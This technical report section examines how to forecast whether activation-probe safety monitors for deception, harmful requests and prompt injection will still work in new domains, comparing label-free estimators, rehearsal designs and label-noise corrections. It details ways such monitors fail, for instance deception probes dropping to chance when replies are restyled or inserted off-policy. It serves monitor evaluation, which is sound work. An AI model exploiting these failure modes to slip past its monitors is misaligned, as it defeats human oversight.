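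A domain classifier is useful mainly for showing how the source and target texts differ. Reading the target texts it recognises most easily may reveal differences in length, language or formatting, some of which the builder can remove. Reducing the activations to perhaps 50 or 100 components before measuring the distance between domains makes it less likely to reach its maximum. Measuring the distance between two random halves of the source data shows what value to expect when there is no shift.

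The most relevant shift is along the probe's own direction. Comparing the mean and spread of the frozen probe's scores on source and target texts measures this shift without extra modelling. If either changes a lot, the old threshold may flag too many texts or too few. The size of the change is a poor guide to AUROC, because the probe can still rank texts correctly after a large change, or rank them in reverse without one.

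| Statistic | What it can warn of | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio or effective rank | Faulty extraction, or one direction dominating the activations | Whether the probe's direction fits the target |
| Domain classifier | Differences in topic, length or format | Whether those differences affect the probe |
| Shift along the probe's direction | A threshold that no longer fits | Whether the ranking has changed |
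| MMD or Fréchet distance | Unusually large shifts, if labelled domains supply a scale | Which direction of transfer will fail |
| Judge's descriptions of components | A probe that relies on source-specific wording | How well it will do on a particular target |

Intrinsic dimension and eigenvalue decay add little to the forecast, because no evidence links either to frozen-probe transfer. MMD and the Fréchet distance are more useful when the forecaster can check on labelled domains whether larger distances go with worse transfer. With only one source domain, the forecaster can't check this, and a large distance should widen the forecast's range more than it lowers the expected AUROC.

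## Estimating performance from the probe's own scores

A frozen probe can score target texts before anyone labels them, and a logistic-regression probe also converts each score into a probability q that the text is positive. Several methods use these outputs and the labelled source data to predict accuracy on the target texts without target labels. They run in seconds and have worked well on image and text classifiers. Most of them assume that a classifier becomes less confident as it makes more mistakes, which may not be true of a probe in a new domain.

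### From confidence to accuracy

The probe's confidence in its answer is the larger of q and 1 − q, so it is 0.9 for a text with q = 0.9 or q = 0.1.

The simplest forecast, average confidence, predicts that the probe's accuracy will equal its mean confidence on the target texts. This assumes that the probe is calibrated on the target domain, meaning that 90% of the answers it gives there with 90% confidence are right. With two classes, the forecast cannot fall below 50%. The attention probe in *Latent Undertow* was less than 3% accurate on one left-out dataset, so average confidence would have been at least 47 points too high.

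Difference of confidences (DoC) estimates out-of-domain accuracy as the measured source accuracy minus the drop in average confidence. If source accuracy is 95% and average confidence falls from 97% on source data to 88% out of domain, DoC predicts 86%. The probe can be miscalibrated, but DoC assumes that the gap between confidence and accuracy (2 points here) is the same in both domains.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, counts unconfident answers instead:

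1. Measure the probe's error on held-out source texts, say 5%.
2. Find the confidence below which 5% of those source texts fall.
3. Count the target texts below the same value. If 18% fall below it, the predicted error is 18% and the predicted accuracy is 82%.

ATC assumes that the share of texts below its confidence threshold equals the probe's error rate in the target domain, as it does in the source domain by construction. Those texts needn't be the ones the probe gets wrong. If a linear probe flags texts with q above 0.5, its confidence depends only on how far the score is from the alarm threshold, so ATC estimates the error rate as the share of scores in a band around the alarm threshold.

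Garg and colleagues prove that ATC estimates accuracy exactly in a simple case that resembles a common way probes fail. A linear classifier uses two features, one that always indicates the label and another that tends to occur with it in the source data, as a turn of phrase might. If that correlation weakens or reverses in the target domain, accuracy falls and ATC correctly predicts the drop. But if the reliable feature also covers a narrower range in the target domain, ATC overestimates accuracy.

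### The record with other classifiers

No published study appears to have tested these methods on probes for a safety property. Recent work in other areas also focuses on error rates or accuracy. For example, *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) estimates a radar detector's error rate from unlabelled echoes. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a second model to predict performance from summary statistics of the source and target data.

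Garg and colleagues compared the methods on image and text classifiers. The table gives the average gap between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points, after calibration on source data. In the "two-model disagreement" column, the predicted error is the rate at which two classifiers disagree.

| Target data | Average confidence | DoC | Two-model disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
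| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Toxic online comments | 11.0 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| New photographs of ImageNet classes | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Living-17, unfamiliar subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 14.5 |

ATC did best in every row. The toxic-comment task is the closest to a safety probe's, since it uses text and has two classes, and ATC's estimate was off by 7 points there. In the last two rows, the classes are kinds of living thing, and the target images show either subtypes from the training data or new ones. ATC's error was more than three times as large on the new subtypes. Testing a deception probe on a kind of lie it wasn't trained on is a similar change, so errors of this size would not be surprising.

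A classifier can be confident while putting almost everything in one class. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, therefore tested scores that combine confidence with dispersity (how evenly the predictions spread over the classes). The best score was the nuclear norm of the matrix of output probabilities, which has a row for each text and a column for each class. This norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and it is divided by its largest possible value (√(2n) for n texts and two classes).

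Across many shifted image sets, the nuclear norm explained 98% of the variation in a classifier's accuracy on average, compared with 89% for ATC and 87% for DoC. These figures come from fitting a line to datasets with known accuracy. A forecaster with labels only from the source domain can't fit that line, and so can't convert a nuclear norm into an accuracy. Deng and colleagues also ranked 45 models on detecting tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital, a two-class task. The rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.77 for the nuclear norm, 0.11 for ATC and 0.05 for DoC.

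Using dispersity assumes that the true classes are fairly balanced. For a perfect, fully confident probe, the nuclear norm is 1 if half the texts are positive and 0.77 if 1% are. A probe that confidently flags nothing gets 0.71, and one that confidently flags a random half of the texts gets 1. The random probe therefore scores higher than the perfect one on ordinary traffic, where few texts are positive. In Deng and colleagues' tests, the combined scores became less reliable once the rarest class had less than 40% as many examples as the most common class. The ratio is far lower for most monitors. Average confidence and DoC remained reliable under imbalance.

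### Why probes can agree and be wrong together

Two-model disagreement forecasts accuracy correctly if two separately trained classifiers disagree exactly as often as either is wrong. That requires their mistakes to overlap by the right amount. If both are 70% accurate and their errors are independent, they disagree on 42% of texts, so the method predicts 58%. If they make identical mistakes, they never disagree, and the method predicts 100%. If both are 30% accurate with independent errors, they again disagree on 42%, so the method still predicts 58%.

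A later method, agreement-on-the-line, corrects for some of this by comparing classifiers' agreement in the two domains. The forecaster trains at least three classifiers, measures how often each pair agrees on source texts and on target texts, converts the rates with Φ⁻¹ (the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution), and fits a line through the resulting points, one per pair. The forecaster then assumes that accuracy follows the same line. If the line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.6, a probe with 95% source accuracy, for which Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.64, has a predicted target accuracy of Φ(1.64 − 0.6) = Φ(1.04), or 85%.

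*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) is the published test closest to forecasting for probes, because it includes linear probes on frozen features. Some of these probes used features from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. When the CLIP probes differed in their random starting weights, the predicted accuracy on corrupted images was off by 15% of the true value on average. The error was 37% when they differed only in the order of the training data, and 36% when they differed only in which part of the data they saw. In these last two cases, the probes agreed almost as often on corrupted images as on source images, so the method predicted too small a drop in accuracy.

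The pattern was less clear for language models. Probes using features from GPT-2 and OPT, two older models, judged whether one sentence follows from another. For GPT-2, the errors were 5.9% with random starting weights, 6.7% with reordered data and 5.3% with different subsets. For OPT, they were 5.4%, 12.4% and 8.6%.

Comparing probes trained from different random starting weights is unlikely to help predict whether the usual safety probe will transfer. Regularised logistic regression has a single best solution, so the starting point matters only if training stops early. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found that linear probes trained with different random seeds to detect answerable questions pointed in very similar directions, though their performance on new datasets varied widely. If a particular turn of phrase predicts the label in the source data, every probe trained on that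 data is likely to use it, and they will all make the same mistakes when it is misleading in the target domain. High agreement among such probes mainly reflects their shared training data.

Agreement between probes should be more informative when their training data is more varied. Natarajan and colleagues' probes performed very differently depending on the wording of the training instructions, but no published study appears to have tested whether agreement between such probes predicts transfer. Researchers could also run the same texts through several language models and train a probe on each. That could work for detecting harmful requests, but less well for detecting deception, because other models' activations don't show what the model that wrote the reply was representing.

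Agreement-on-the-line isn't reliable if the pairs of classifiers don't lie close to a line, which can be checked without labels. On ImageNet pictures with random noise added, the fit was poor (R² = 0.89), and the method's forecasts were off by about 50%, against 13% for ATC. Where the fit was good, agreement-on-the-line usually did better than ATC, sometimes by a wide margin. For CLIP probes tested on product photographs, its forecasts were off by 12–15%, against 84% for ATC.

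### When accuracy is the wrong thing to forecast

All these methods were built mainly to predict accuracy, while probe studies usually report AUROC or recall at a fixed false positive rate. For instance, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses AUROC and recall at a 1% false positive rate so that class imbalance doesn't skew the results.

If 1% of texts are positive, a probe that catches 90% of them with a 2% false positive rate has an accuracy of 97.9%, while a probe that never flags anything has an accuracy of 99%. Choosing the probe with the higher forecast accuracy would therefore select the useless one, even if the forecasts were perfect. Since 99% of the texts are negative, average confidence and ATC mostly measure how confident the probe is on negative texts.

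Accuracy also depends on the threshold. Suppose source negatives score around −1 and positives around +1, each with a spread of 1, and the classes are balanced. A probe that flags scores above 0 is right 84% of the time, and ATC predicts its error by counting the scores within 0.33 of the threshold.

| Target scores | True accuracy | True AUROC | Accuracy predicted by ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as source | 84% | 0.92 | 84% |
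| Every score 2 higher | 58% | 0.92 | 92% |
| Classes half as far apart | 69% | 0.76 | 77% |
| Both classes centred on 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 74% |
| Classes swapped | 16% | 0.08 | 84% |

When every score rises by 2, most negatives score above the threshold, many of them with high confidence. Accuracy falls by 26 points, but ATC predicts a rise, as would average confidence and DoC. The ranking is as good as before, so lowering every score by 2 (or raising the threshold by the same amount) would fully restore accuracy. In the fourth row the probe is useless, yet ATC still predicts 74% because the spread of scores within each class is unchanged. When the classes are swapped, the unlabelled scores are identical to the source scores, so the forecast can't change.

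### Estimating AUROC without labels

To estimate AUROC instead of accuracy, a forecaster can use each target text's probability q of being positive as a soft label. Each ordered pair of different texts (i, j) gets the weight qᵢ(1 − qⱼ), the chance that i is positive and j is negative. The estimated AUROC is the share of the total weight from pairs in which i has the higher score. For four texts with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, those pairs have 3.03 of the total weight of 3.36, which gives an estimate of 0.90.

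Soft labels can also be used to estimate metrics that depend on the threshold, such as recall. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) describes the calculation. The expected number of true positives is the sum of q over the flagged texts, and the expected number of false negatives is the sum of q over the rest. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe in the example has 1.5 expected true positives and 0.4 expected false negatives, so its estimated recall is 79%.

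These estimates assume that q is calibrated on the target domain. Doubling the probe's scores makes it more confident without changing its ranking, but raises the estimated AUROC in the example from 0.90 to 0.98. Adding 2 to every score instead barely changes the estimated AUROC, but raises the expected number of positives from 1.9 to 3.1 out of four texts. The estimated AUROC also can't fall below 0.5, because texts with higher scores always get higher probabilities of being positive, so an inverted probe still appears to rank texts correctly.

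Calibration is unreliable in new domains. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that it varied between evaluation sets and the probes mostly underestimated the stakes compared with GPT-4o's ratings. Zhang and colleagues found that probes trained on either GSM8K or MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, stayed well calibrated on the other set but were less well calibrated on the harder AIME. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes a correction for unlabelled target data. The method divides the source data into confidence bins, measures the accuracy in each, and scales these accuracies by the ratio of estimated target accuracy to source accuracy. Because the correction relies on an estimate of target accuracy, the corrected probabilities can't provide independent support for that estimate.

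A two-component mixture doesn't need calibrated probabilities. It assumes that the target scores come from two overlapping normal distributions, one for each class, and fits them by alternating two steps. The first computes the probability that each text belongs to the upper distribution. The second uses those probabilities as weights to re-estimate each distribution's centre, spread and share of the texts. The distance between the centres, relative to the spreads, then gives the AUROC by the same Gaussian formula as before. In the table's second row, the centres move from −1 and +1 to 1 and 3. They are still 2 apart, so an ideal fit gives the correct AUROC of 0.92, whereas ATC's estimate was wrong.

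The two-labellings argument applies here too, so the fit can't show which hump is positive. The AUROC is 0.92 if the upper hump is positive and 0.08 if the lower one is. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) includes a theoretical analysis that uses unlabelled texts to locate the components and labelled ones to identify which class each component represents. With 20 labels and scores from several classifiers, the paper's practical method estimated AUROC to within 3.6 points on average. The method starts by assigning labels according to the classifiers' average score, so without any true labels it would rely on the assumption that high scores mean positive.

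The humps may also correspond to something other than the classes, such as short and long replies. This is more likely when positives are rare. A sample of 1,000 texts with 1% positives contains only about ten positives, so the second component may fit a long tail of negatives instead. *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (2012), an early paper on mixtures, notes that individual labels can strongly affect estimated performance in the tails of the score distribution. A threshold for 1% false positives is in the tail of the negatives, so an estimate of recall at that threshold is especially unreliable.

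Other methods estimate only the share of positives. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), for example, assumes label shift, under which the AUROC doesn't change. Such methods can help predict what share of alarms will be correct, but they rule out by assumption the drop in AUROC that a transfer forecast is meant to predict.

### A formal test for a drop in accuracy

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier's outputs to test whether its accuracy on unlabelled data is at most m points lower than on a labelled test set. The method computes twelve signals from these outputs, such as confidence and entropy, and fits a logistic regression on a separate labelled source set to predict from the signals whether each answer is correct. A linear probe has only one score, so all twelve signals would be functions of it.

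Next, the filter averages the predicted probability of being correct over the test set and over the new data, and compares the two averages with a non-inferiority test. The test assumes that accuracy on the new data is more than m points lower, and rejects this assumption only on strong evidence. If the test rejects it, the filter returns "suitable". Otherwise, it returns "inconclusive", which can mean either that the classifier does worse on the new data or that the sample is too small.

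In nearly 29,000 trials on satellite images with m = 0, accuracy dropped by more than 3 points about 8,400 times, and the filter never returned "suitable" in those cases. When accuracy rose by more than 3 points, the filter returned "suitable" at least 80% of the time. On toxic comments, 93.3% of its decisions were correct, but the new data came from the same distribution as the test data.

The 5% limit on false approvals holds only if the forecaster knows how far the estimated accuracies are from the true ones. Let δ be estimated minus true accuracy. (The paper's definition of δ has the opposite sign from its proof, and this is the sign that works.) The corrected margin is

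m′ = m + δ_source − δ_target

Suppose m is 3 points, and the estimated accuracy is 1 point too low on source data and 8 points too high on target data. Then m′ = 3 − 1 − 8 = −6, so the estimated accuracy must be at least 6 points higher on target data than on source data before the filter should approve. The error on target data, δ_target, can't be measured without target labels, so Pouget and colleagues suggest collecting a small labelled sample from time to time. They left the margin uncorrected in their main experiments.

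Pouget and colleagues limit the method to accuracy and covariate shift, and the restriction to accuracy is a serious problem for a monitor. If 1% of texts are positive and recall falls from 90% to zero, accuracy falls by at most 0.9 percentage points. A filter that allows a one-point drop in accuracy could therefore correctly approve a probe that no longer detects any positive texts.

### The share of ordinary traffic that the probe flags

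One label-free forecast needs almost no assumptions about how the probe behaves: when positives are rare, the flagged share of traffic approximates the false positive rate. With a share p of positives, the exact relation is

flagged share = (1 − p) × false positive rate + p × recall

Suppose an operator set the threshold for 1% false positives on source data, and the probe flags 620 of 10,000 requests from a new product. If at most one request in a thousand is an attack, the false positive rate in this sample is between 6.1% and 6.2%, whatever the recall. Sampling error adds about half a percentage point either way, or more if many of the requests are near-copies of one another. The old threshold no longer gives 1% false positives, but the operator can raise it until the probe flags about 1% of the traffic.

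This check would have revealed the excess false alarms that Tehabsim and colleagues found on real users' prompts. It requires only an upper limit on p, which an operator can often get from past investigations or by using traffic where attacks are implausible. The limit has to be well below the intended false positive rate. If the target is 0.1% and attacks could make up 0.1% of traffic, every flagged request might be a real attack, and raising the threshold could make the monitor miss those attacks.

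The flagged share gives no information about recall. A probe that flags a random 1% of requests has the intended false positive rate and catches 1% of attacks. After Tehabsim and colleagues reset their thresholds, average detection with Vicuna fell from 76.5% to 40.3%, and they needed labelled attacks to measure the drop.

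## Rehearsing transfer on labelled or generated domains

Forecasting AUROC or recall requires labelled positives. If the target domain has none yet, a forecaster can rehearse the transfer on other domains by training the probe on some, testing it on others, and using the results as a forecast for the target. The data for these domains can come from existing labelled datasets or from examples that a language model writes for the purpose. A rehearsal measures transfer directly, but only between domains other than the target, so the forecast depends on how well those domains represent it.

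### Leaving out one kind at a time

The usual design is leave-one-domain-out testing:

1. List the kinds of situation that the concept covers. The kinds should differ in format, length, authorship and whatever prompts the behaviour, as well as in topic.
2. Collect positive and negative examples of each kind.
3. Leave out one kind and train the probe on all the others. Freeze it, including its threshold, and record its AUROC, recall and false positive rate on the kind left out.
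4. Repeat this for every kind.
5. Train the final probe on all the kinds, and use the spread of the recorded results as the forecast.

Suppose that six kinds of deception give AUROCs of 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.79 and 0.55 (invented numbers). The average is 0.82, but forecasting only that figure would leave out the failure at 0.55. If the target is like another random draw from the same pool, its AUROC is about equally likely to take any of seven places in the ranking. It then has about a one in seven chance of falling below 0.55 and a five in seven chance of falling between 0.55 and 0.94. For the range from lowest to highest to cover a new domain 90% of the time, there would need to be 19 kinds. These odds are approximate because the six probes share most of their training data.

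The target domain is rarely a random draw from the rehearsal domains, so a forecaster who has read some target texts should give more weight to results on similar kinds of text. In experiments by Hopkins and colleagues, detectors trained on other types of lie almost never recognised deliberate underperformance, although a detector trained on one type of feigned inability transferred well to another. The average transfer across all types would have been a poor forecast for either case.

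Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested probes on 17 datasets of prompts. The probes had to separate ordinary prompts from attacks, which included jailbreaks, harmful requests and prompt injections (instructions hidden in, say, an email that an AI agent reads). The probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, which draws training and test examples from the same datasets, but 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training and used for testing. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

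The results for single datasets varied far more than that. At the default threshold, the Llama probe's recall on the six attack-only datasets was 99%, 91%, 79%, 71%, 56% and 43%. Its false positive rate on five harmless datasets ranged from 0.4% to 17.4%. The pattern did not carry over to other models either. On InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, the Llama probe detected 99% of attacks and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe detected none. A rehearsal therefore has to use the model that the probe will monitor.

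The 0.912 needs careful interpretation because Fomin pooled the predictions of all 17 probes. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one class and so have no AUROC of their own. Many of the pooled comparisons therefore set an attack from one dataset against a harmless prompt from another, scored by a different probe. One-class datasets also let a probe predict the label in training by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the raw activations 89% of the time. Including both classes in every kind avoids both problems but doesn't remove the gap. On four datasets with both classes, accuracy still fell by 1 to 25 points when Fomin left the dataset out.

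Two datasets with different names may also belong to the same domain. Fomin merged Gandalf and Mosscap because they use the same system prompts, so training on one would have made the other an easy test. Fomin warns that the method understates the real gap when datasets share a methodology.

### Choosing the layer inside the rehearsal

A builder who tries every layer and reports the best left-out result has used the left-out labels to build the probe. If 32 layers are equally good and each measured AUROC has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of the 32 will look about 0.04 better than it is. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, so the bias is usually smaller, but it is always upward.

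The remedy is a second loop inside the first. With six kinds, the builder sets aside kind A, leaves out each of the other five in turn, and picks the layer with the best average result. The builder then trains on all five at that layer and tests once on A. Repeating this with B set aside may lead to a different layer. The outer results then reflect any performance lost by choosing a layer without target labels, as the builder will have to do for the real target. With stored activations and logistic regression, the additional fits take little compute.

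The same rule applies to every other choice that could depend on the data, such as how to combine tokens or how strongly to regularise. If the builder filters components using a language model's ratings, as Yoo and Skapars did, the filtering also belongs inside the loop.

For the comparison between models, Fomin chose the layer and token position by average left-out accuracy, so those results are slightly optimistic. On Llama, the average hardly depended on the layer (82.3% at layer 27, 81.8% at layer 31). Results on individual datasets depended much more on the token position. Reading the last token before the reply instead of the last token of the user's message raised recall from 43% to 65% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but cut it from 71% to 29% on a set of email injections. Tuning the position on either dataset and then reporting the result on that same dataset would have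 badly inflated the forecast.

Bajwa and Poesio chose their layer by cross-validation within the training data. This avoids using the test labels, but it favours layers that work well on familiar data, and Kamiński and colleagues found that such layers can transfer badly. The inner loop instead selects layers by how well they transfer.

The best training method can also change with the domain. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) compared logistic regression with class-mean directions on seven safety benchmarks, combining the scores from all layers for each method. On new prompts from the training benchmarks, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.911 for class-mean directions. When they held out whole benchmarks, class-mean directions separated the classes more reliably on the hardest ones, which Sim and Park had chosen before comparing methods. A builder using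 ordinary cross-validation would therefore have picked logistic regression, the less reliable method on those hardest benchmarks.

### What kind-to-kind transfer predicts

The largest study of rehearsals for monitoring probes is Ankush Checkervarty's *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*. It covers three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The first two have four evaluation sets each and the third has six, for fourteen kinds of conversation in total. The high-stakes sets are chatbot conversations, medical transcriptions, doctor–patient dialogues and records of an AI using software tools. The main probe reads layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B, scores each token linearly, and averages the scores with learned weights.

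Four language models wrote training conversations from a description of the concept's kinds. Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind and measured its AUROC, called T, on the other kinds. He did this once with generated conversations and once with real ones from separate development sets. He also scored the same probes on the evaluation sets.

| Concept | Training examples | T | Same probes on the evaluation sets | R predicted from T | R measured |
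|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes (4 kinds) | Generated | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| High-stakes | Real | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Harmful (4 kinds) | Generated | 0.86 | 0.73 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Harmful | Real | 0.75 | 0.74 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Instruction (6 kinds) | Generated | 0.80 | 0.66 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| Instruction | Real | 0.59 | 0.63 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

The last two columns concern how much training data a concept needs, which is the question the study set out to answer. For each kind, Checkervarty found the half-gain size, the number of training examples at which a probe has made half of the improvement that more data would eventually bring. R is the half-gain size for a mixture of all the kinds divided by the half-gain size for the target's own kind. If any kind is as useful as any other, R is 1. If only the target's own kind helps, a mixture of K kinds has to be K times as large, so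 R is K. T should be close to 1 in the first case and close to 0.5 in the second, and a straight line between those two points gives

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

For instruction-following with real examples, K is 6 and T is 0.59, so R is 1 + 10 × 0.41 = 5.1. Probes trained on a kind's own examples had a median half-gain size of 17, so the rule predicts about 17 × 5.1 ≈ 87 for the mixture. The measured median was 75. On individual evaluation sets, the predicted R was within a factor of two of the measured R for 12 of 14 sets with real examples and 8 of 13 sets with generated ones.

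So T is useful for deciding how many examples to collect and whether they must cover every kind, but it is a much weaker predictor for a single target. Among the six instruction sets, the correlation between T and the half-gain size was −0.03 with real examples and 0.09 with generated ones. T indicated that instruction-following needs more data than the other two concepts, but not which kinds of instruction-following would need the most.

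T also comes from probes trained on a single kind, whereas a builder will normally train on all of them. Training on every kind except the target's is closer to normal practice. With real examples, the remaining kinds supplied 95% of the AUROC gain for high-stakes situations, 76% for harmful replies and 51% for instruction-following. The last figure is poor, but much better than you would expect from a T of 0.59. The leave-one-out results are therefore better for predicting how much a probe will transfer, and the kind-to-kind results are better for seeing which kinds transfer to which others.

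Checkervarty tested 118 ways to predict the data need from the activations before generating anything. The predictors, tried on the fourteen evaluation sets, included the Fisher ratio (how far apart the classes lie relative to their spread), the number of principal components needed, and learning curves on the evaluation data itself. None did well enough. The best had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the half-gain size, but its typical error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.9 for simply using the concept's average. With so many candidates, a result at least that strong would occur by chance 44% of the time. The test covered only data need on fourteen sets, so it doesn't rule out a useful predictor of AUROC, but it gives a forecaster less reason to expect a statistic that takes little compute to replace the rehearsal.

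### Why generated examples look too easy

For three concepts, probes trained on generated conversations had AUROCs of 0.98, 0.86 and 0.80 on other generated conversations, but only 0.80, 0.73 and 0.66 on the evaluation sets. Using the generated T as a forecast would have overestimated AUROC by 13 to 18 points. The concepts ranked in the same order on both, so a generated rehearsal could still have shown which one most needed real labels.

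With real examples, the two AUROC columns differ by at most 0.04. However, the development and evaluation sets come from the same sources, and the rehearsal already contained every kind of evaluation set. The difference could have been larger for a new kind of set.

Generated kinds probably resemble one another because the same model wrote them all, repeating the same patterns and favouring clear-cut cases. They also miss some of what real conversations contain. With real examples of a kind, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 on that kind, while the median for generated examples levelled off at between 0.84 and 0.96, depending on the concept. Generating more examples didn't close the gap. For some kinds, writing the prompts after reading real samples raised the plateau by up to 0.23. A forecaster with even a few unlabelled target texts could therefore try showing them to the generator.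 Training a probe on one generator's texts and testing it on another's is also worth trying.

The design of the examples can remove some shortcuts in advance. In three of Checkervarty's four harmful-reply sets, each prompt appears once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one, so a probe that detects only the topic scores at chance. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, the user is right and the model agrees in 29% of the honest examples, so a probe that detects only agreement misclassifies them. For deception, they apply the probe only to the reply, because the system prompt contains the word "honest" or "deceptive".

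A rehearsal can also mislead if its training data is off-policy, meaning that the monitored model didn't produce it. For example, a person or another model may write a lie that the builder inserts as the monitored model's own turn. The words can then be right while the model's activations differ from those it has when it generates a lie itself. Nathalie Kirch and colleagues tested off-policy data for eight behaviours in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2026). The effect of the generation method varied greatly between behaviours, and Checkervarty reports that it mattered most for those defined by the intent behind a reply rather than its surface form. Deception probes also lost the most AUROC when the domain changed. A rehearsal on scripted lies is therefore weaker evidence for a deception monitor than a rehearsal on scripted requests is for a harmful-request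 monitor, since requests come from users anyway.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), one existing probe scored 0.982 on Gemma 3 27B's own replies but 0.201 on replies inserted for the model under a shared persona. Another fell from 1.000 to 0.171 on Gemma 4 31B. The paper's own probe scored at least 0.900 in both conditions on all three models tested, so the failure isn't inevitable. But a forecaster who had rehearsed on only one condition would have learned very little about the other.

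### Rehearsals that share a template

Perfect rehearsal results may only mean that the domains were too similar, although poor results are a clear warning. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to detect lies about geography, science and history. Each domain had twelve facts, with an honest answer and a lie for each. The AUROC was 1.000 in all six transfers from one domain to another, and every layer had an AUROC of at least 0.965.

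All the lies came from the same roleplay template, which opens with an invitation to play a fiction game, and all the honest answers followed short, direct questions. Nyoma points out that a probe that recognised the template would score 1.000 on every transfer, whatever it had learned about lying. Nyoma proposes the stricter test of training on the roleplay lies and testing on another format, such as a bluffing game in which the model invents its own lie. A separate experiment in *Rift* suggests that probes might do worse on such a test. It moved probes between model families using a description of the activations that different models share. The mean AUROC was 0.933 when only the family changed, and 0.821 when the way of eliciting the lie changed too.

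Style can mislead in the same way. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On clean data, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998. The researchers then rewrote the texts in eight styles, such as pirate talk, slang and formal academic prose. The mean AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, about chance, for the largest. When they added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, the mean AUROC rose to 0.979 and 0.983, respectively.

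So the activations still contained the signal, but the narrow training data had kept the probes from finding a direction that still worked after the change. For predicting transfer, the second experiment is a fairer rehearsal than the first if the target differs from the training data mainly in style. It doesn't show how the probes would do on a new kind of deception. Transfer between the paper's deception datasets also failed, and the choice of layer didn't explain the failure.

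A builder can look for a shared template by varying both the topic of the lies and the way they are elicited. With three topics and three ways of eliciting lies, there are nine combinations. The builder leaves out one topic and one elicitation method, and trains the probe on the four combinations that involve neither. The probe is then tested separately on the two combinations with only a new topic, the two with only a new elicitation method, and the one where both are new. If the AUROC is 0.99 when only the topic is new and 0.65 when only the elicitation method is new, the average over held-out topics would overestimate how well the probe transfers to new elicitation methods.

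A classifier trained on word counts is an easier check to run. If it transfers between the domains as well as the probe does, the domains share wording that separates the classes, and the rehearsal can't show that the probe has learned anything beyond that wording. Such a classifier would presumably have scored perfectly on the roleplay prompts in *Rift*, since only the lies had the fiction-game opening.

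### Correcting for machine-made labels

A forecaster can have a language model label real target texts instead of writing synthetic ones. This removes the gap between generated and real text but adds labelling errors. If those errors are unrelated to the probe's scores, a simple formula corrects the AUROC.

Suppose that 10% of the texts labelled deceptive are really honest, and that 5% of those labelled honest are really deceptive. Draw one text from each labelled class. With probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, both labels are right, and the probe ranks the pair correctly with a probability equal to its true AUROC, A. With probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, both labels are wrong, and the pair counts as correct with probability 1 − A. In the remaining 14% of cases, both texts really belong to the same class, so the chance is one half. Altogether,

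observed AUROC = 0.855A + 0.005(1 − A) + 0.07 = 0.85A + 0.075

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove the general version. If α and β are the contaminated shares of the labelled positives and labelled negatives, then

observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Here the factor is 0.85. An observed AUROC of 0.78 is 0.28 above chance, so the true AUROC is 0.5 + 0.28/0.85, or about 0.83.

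When positives are rare, the contaminated shares can be very different from the judge's error rates. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are attacks, and the judge misses 10% of attacks and flags 2% of harmless requests. It labels 90 real attacks and 198 harmless requests as attacks, so 69% of the labelled positives are wrong. The factor falls to about 0.31, and a probe with a true AUROC of 0.95 appears to have an AUROC of 0.64.

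The correction assumes that honest replies the judge mislabels as deceptive have the same distribution of probe scores as other honest replies, and that the same holds for mislabelled deceptive replies. This assumption fails whenever the judge and the probe make the same mistakes. Suppose both treat an evasive tone as deceit, so that the probe scores mislabelled honest replies like deceptive ones and mislabelled deceptive replies like honest ones. With equally large labelled classes and the same 10% and 5% contamination, an observed AUROC of 0.78 then corresponds to a true AUROC of about 0.74. The correction would raise the estimate to 0.83 when it should lower it.

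Borderline texts cause a milder version of the same problem. The judge is more likely to mislabel a reply that is hard to classify, and the probe is more likely to give it a middling score, so the corrected AUROC is again too high. The formula can also correct too little, for example when a judge given only the text misses the most polished lies and the probe scores them even higher than other lies.

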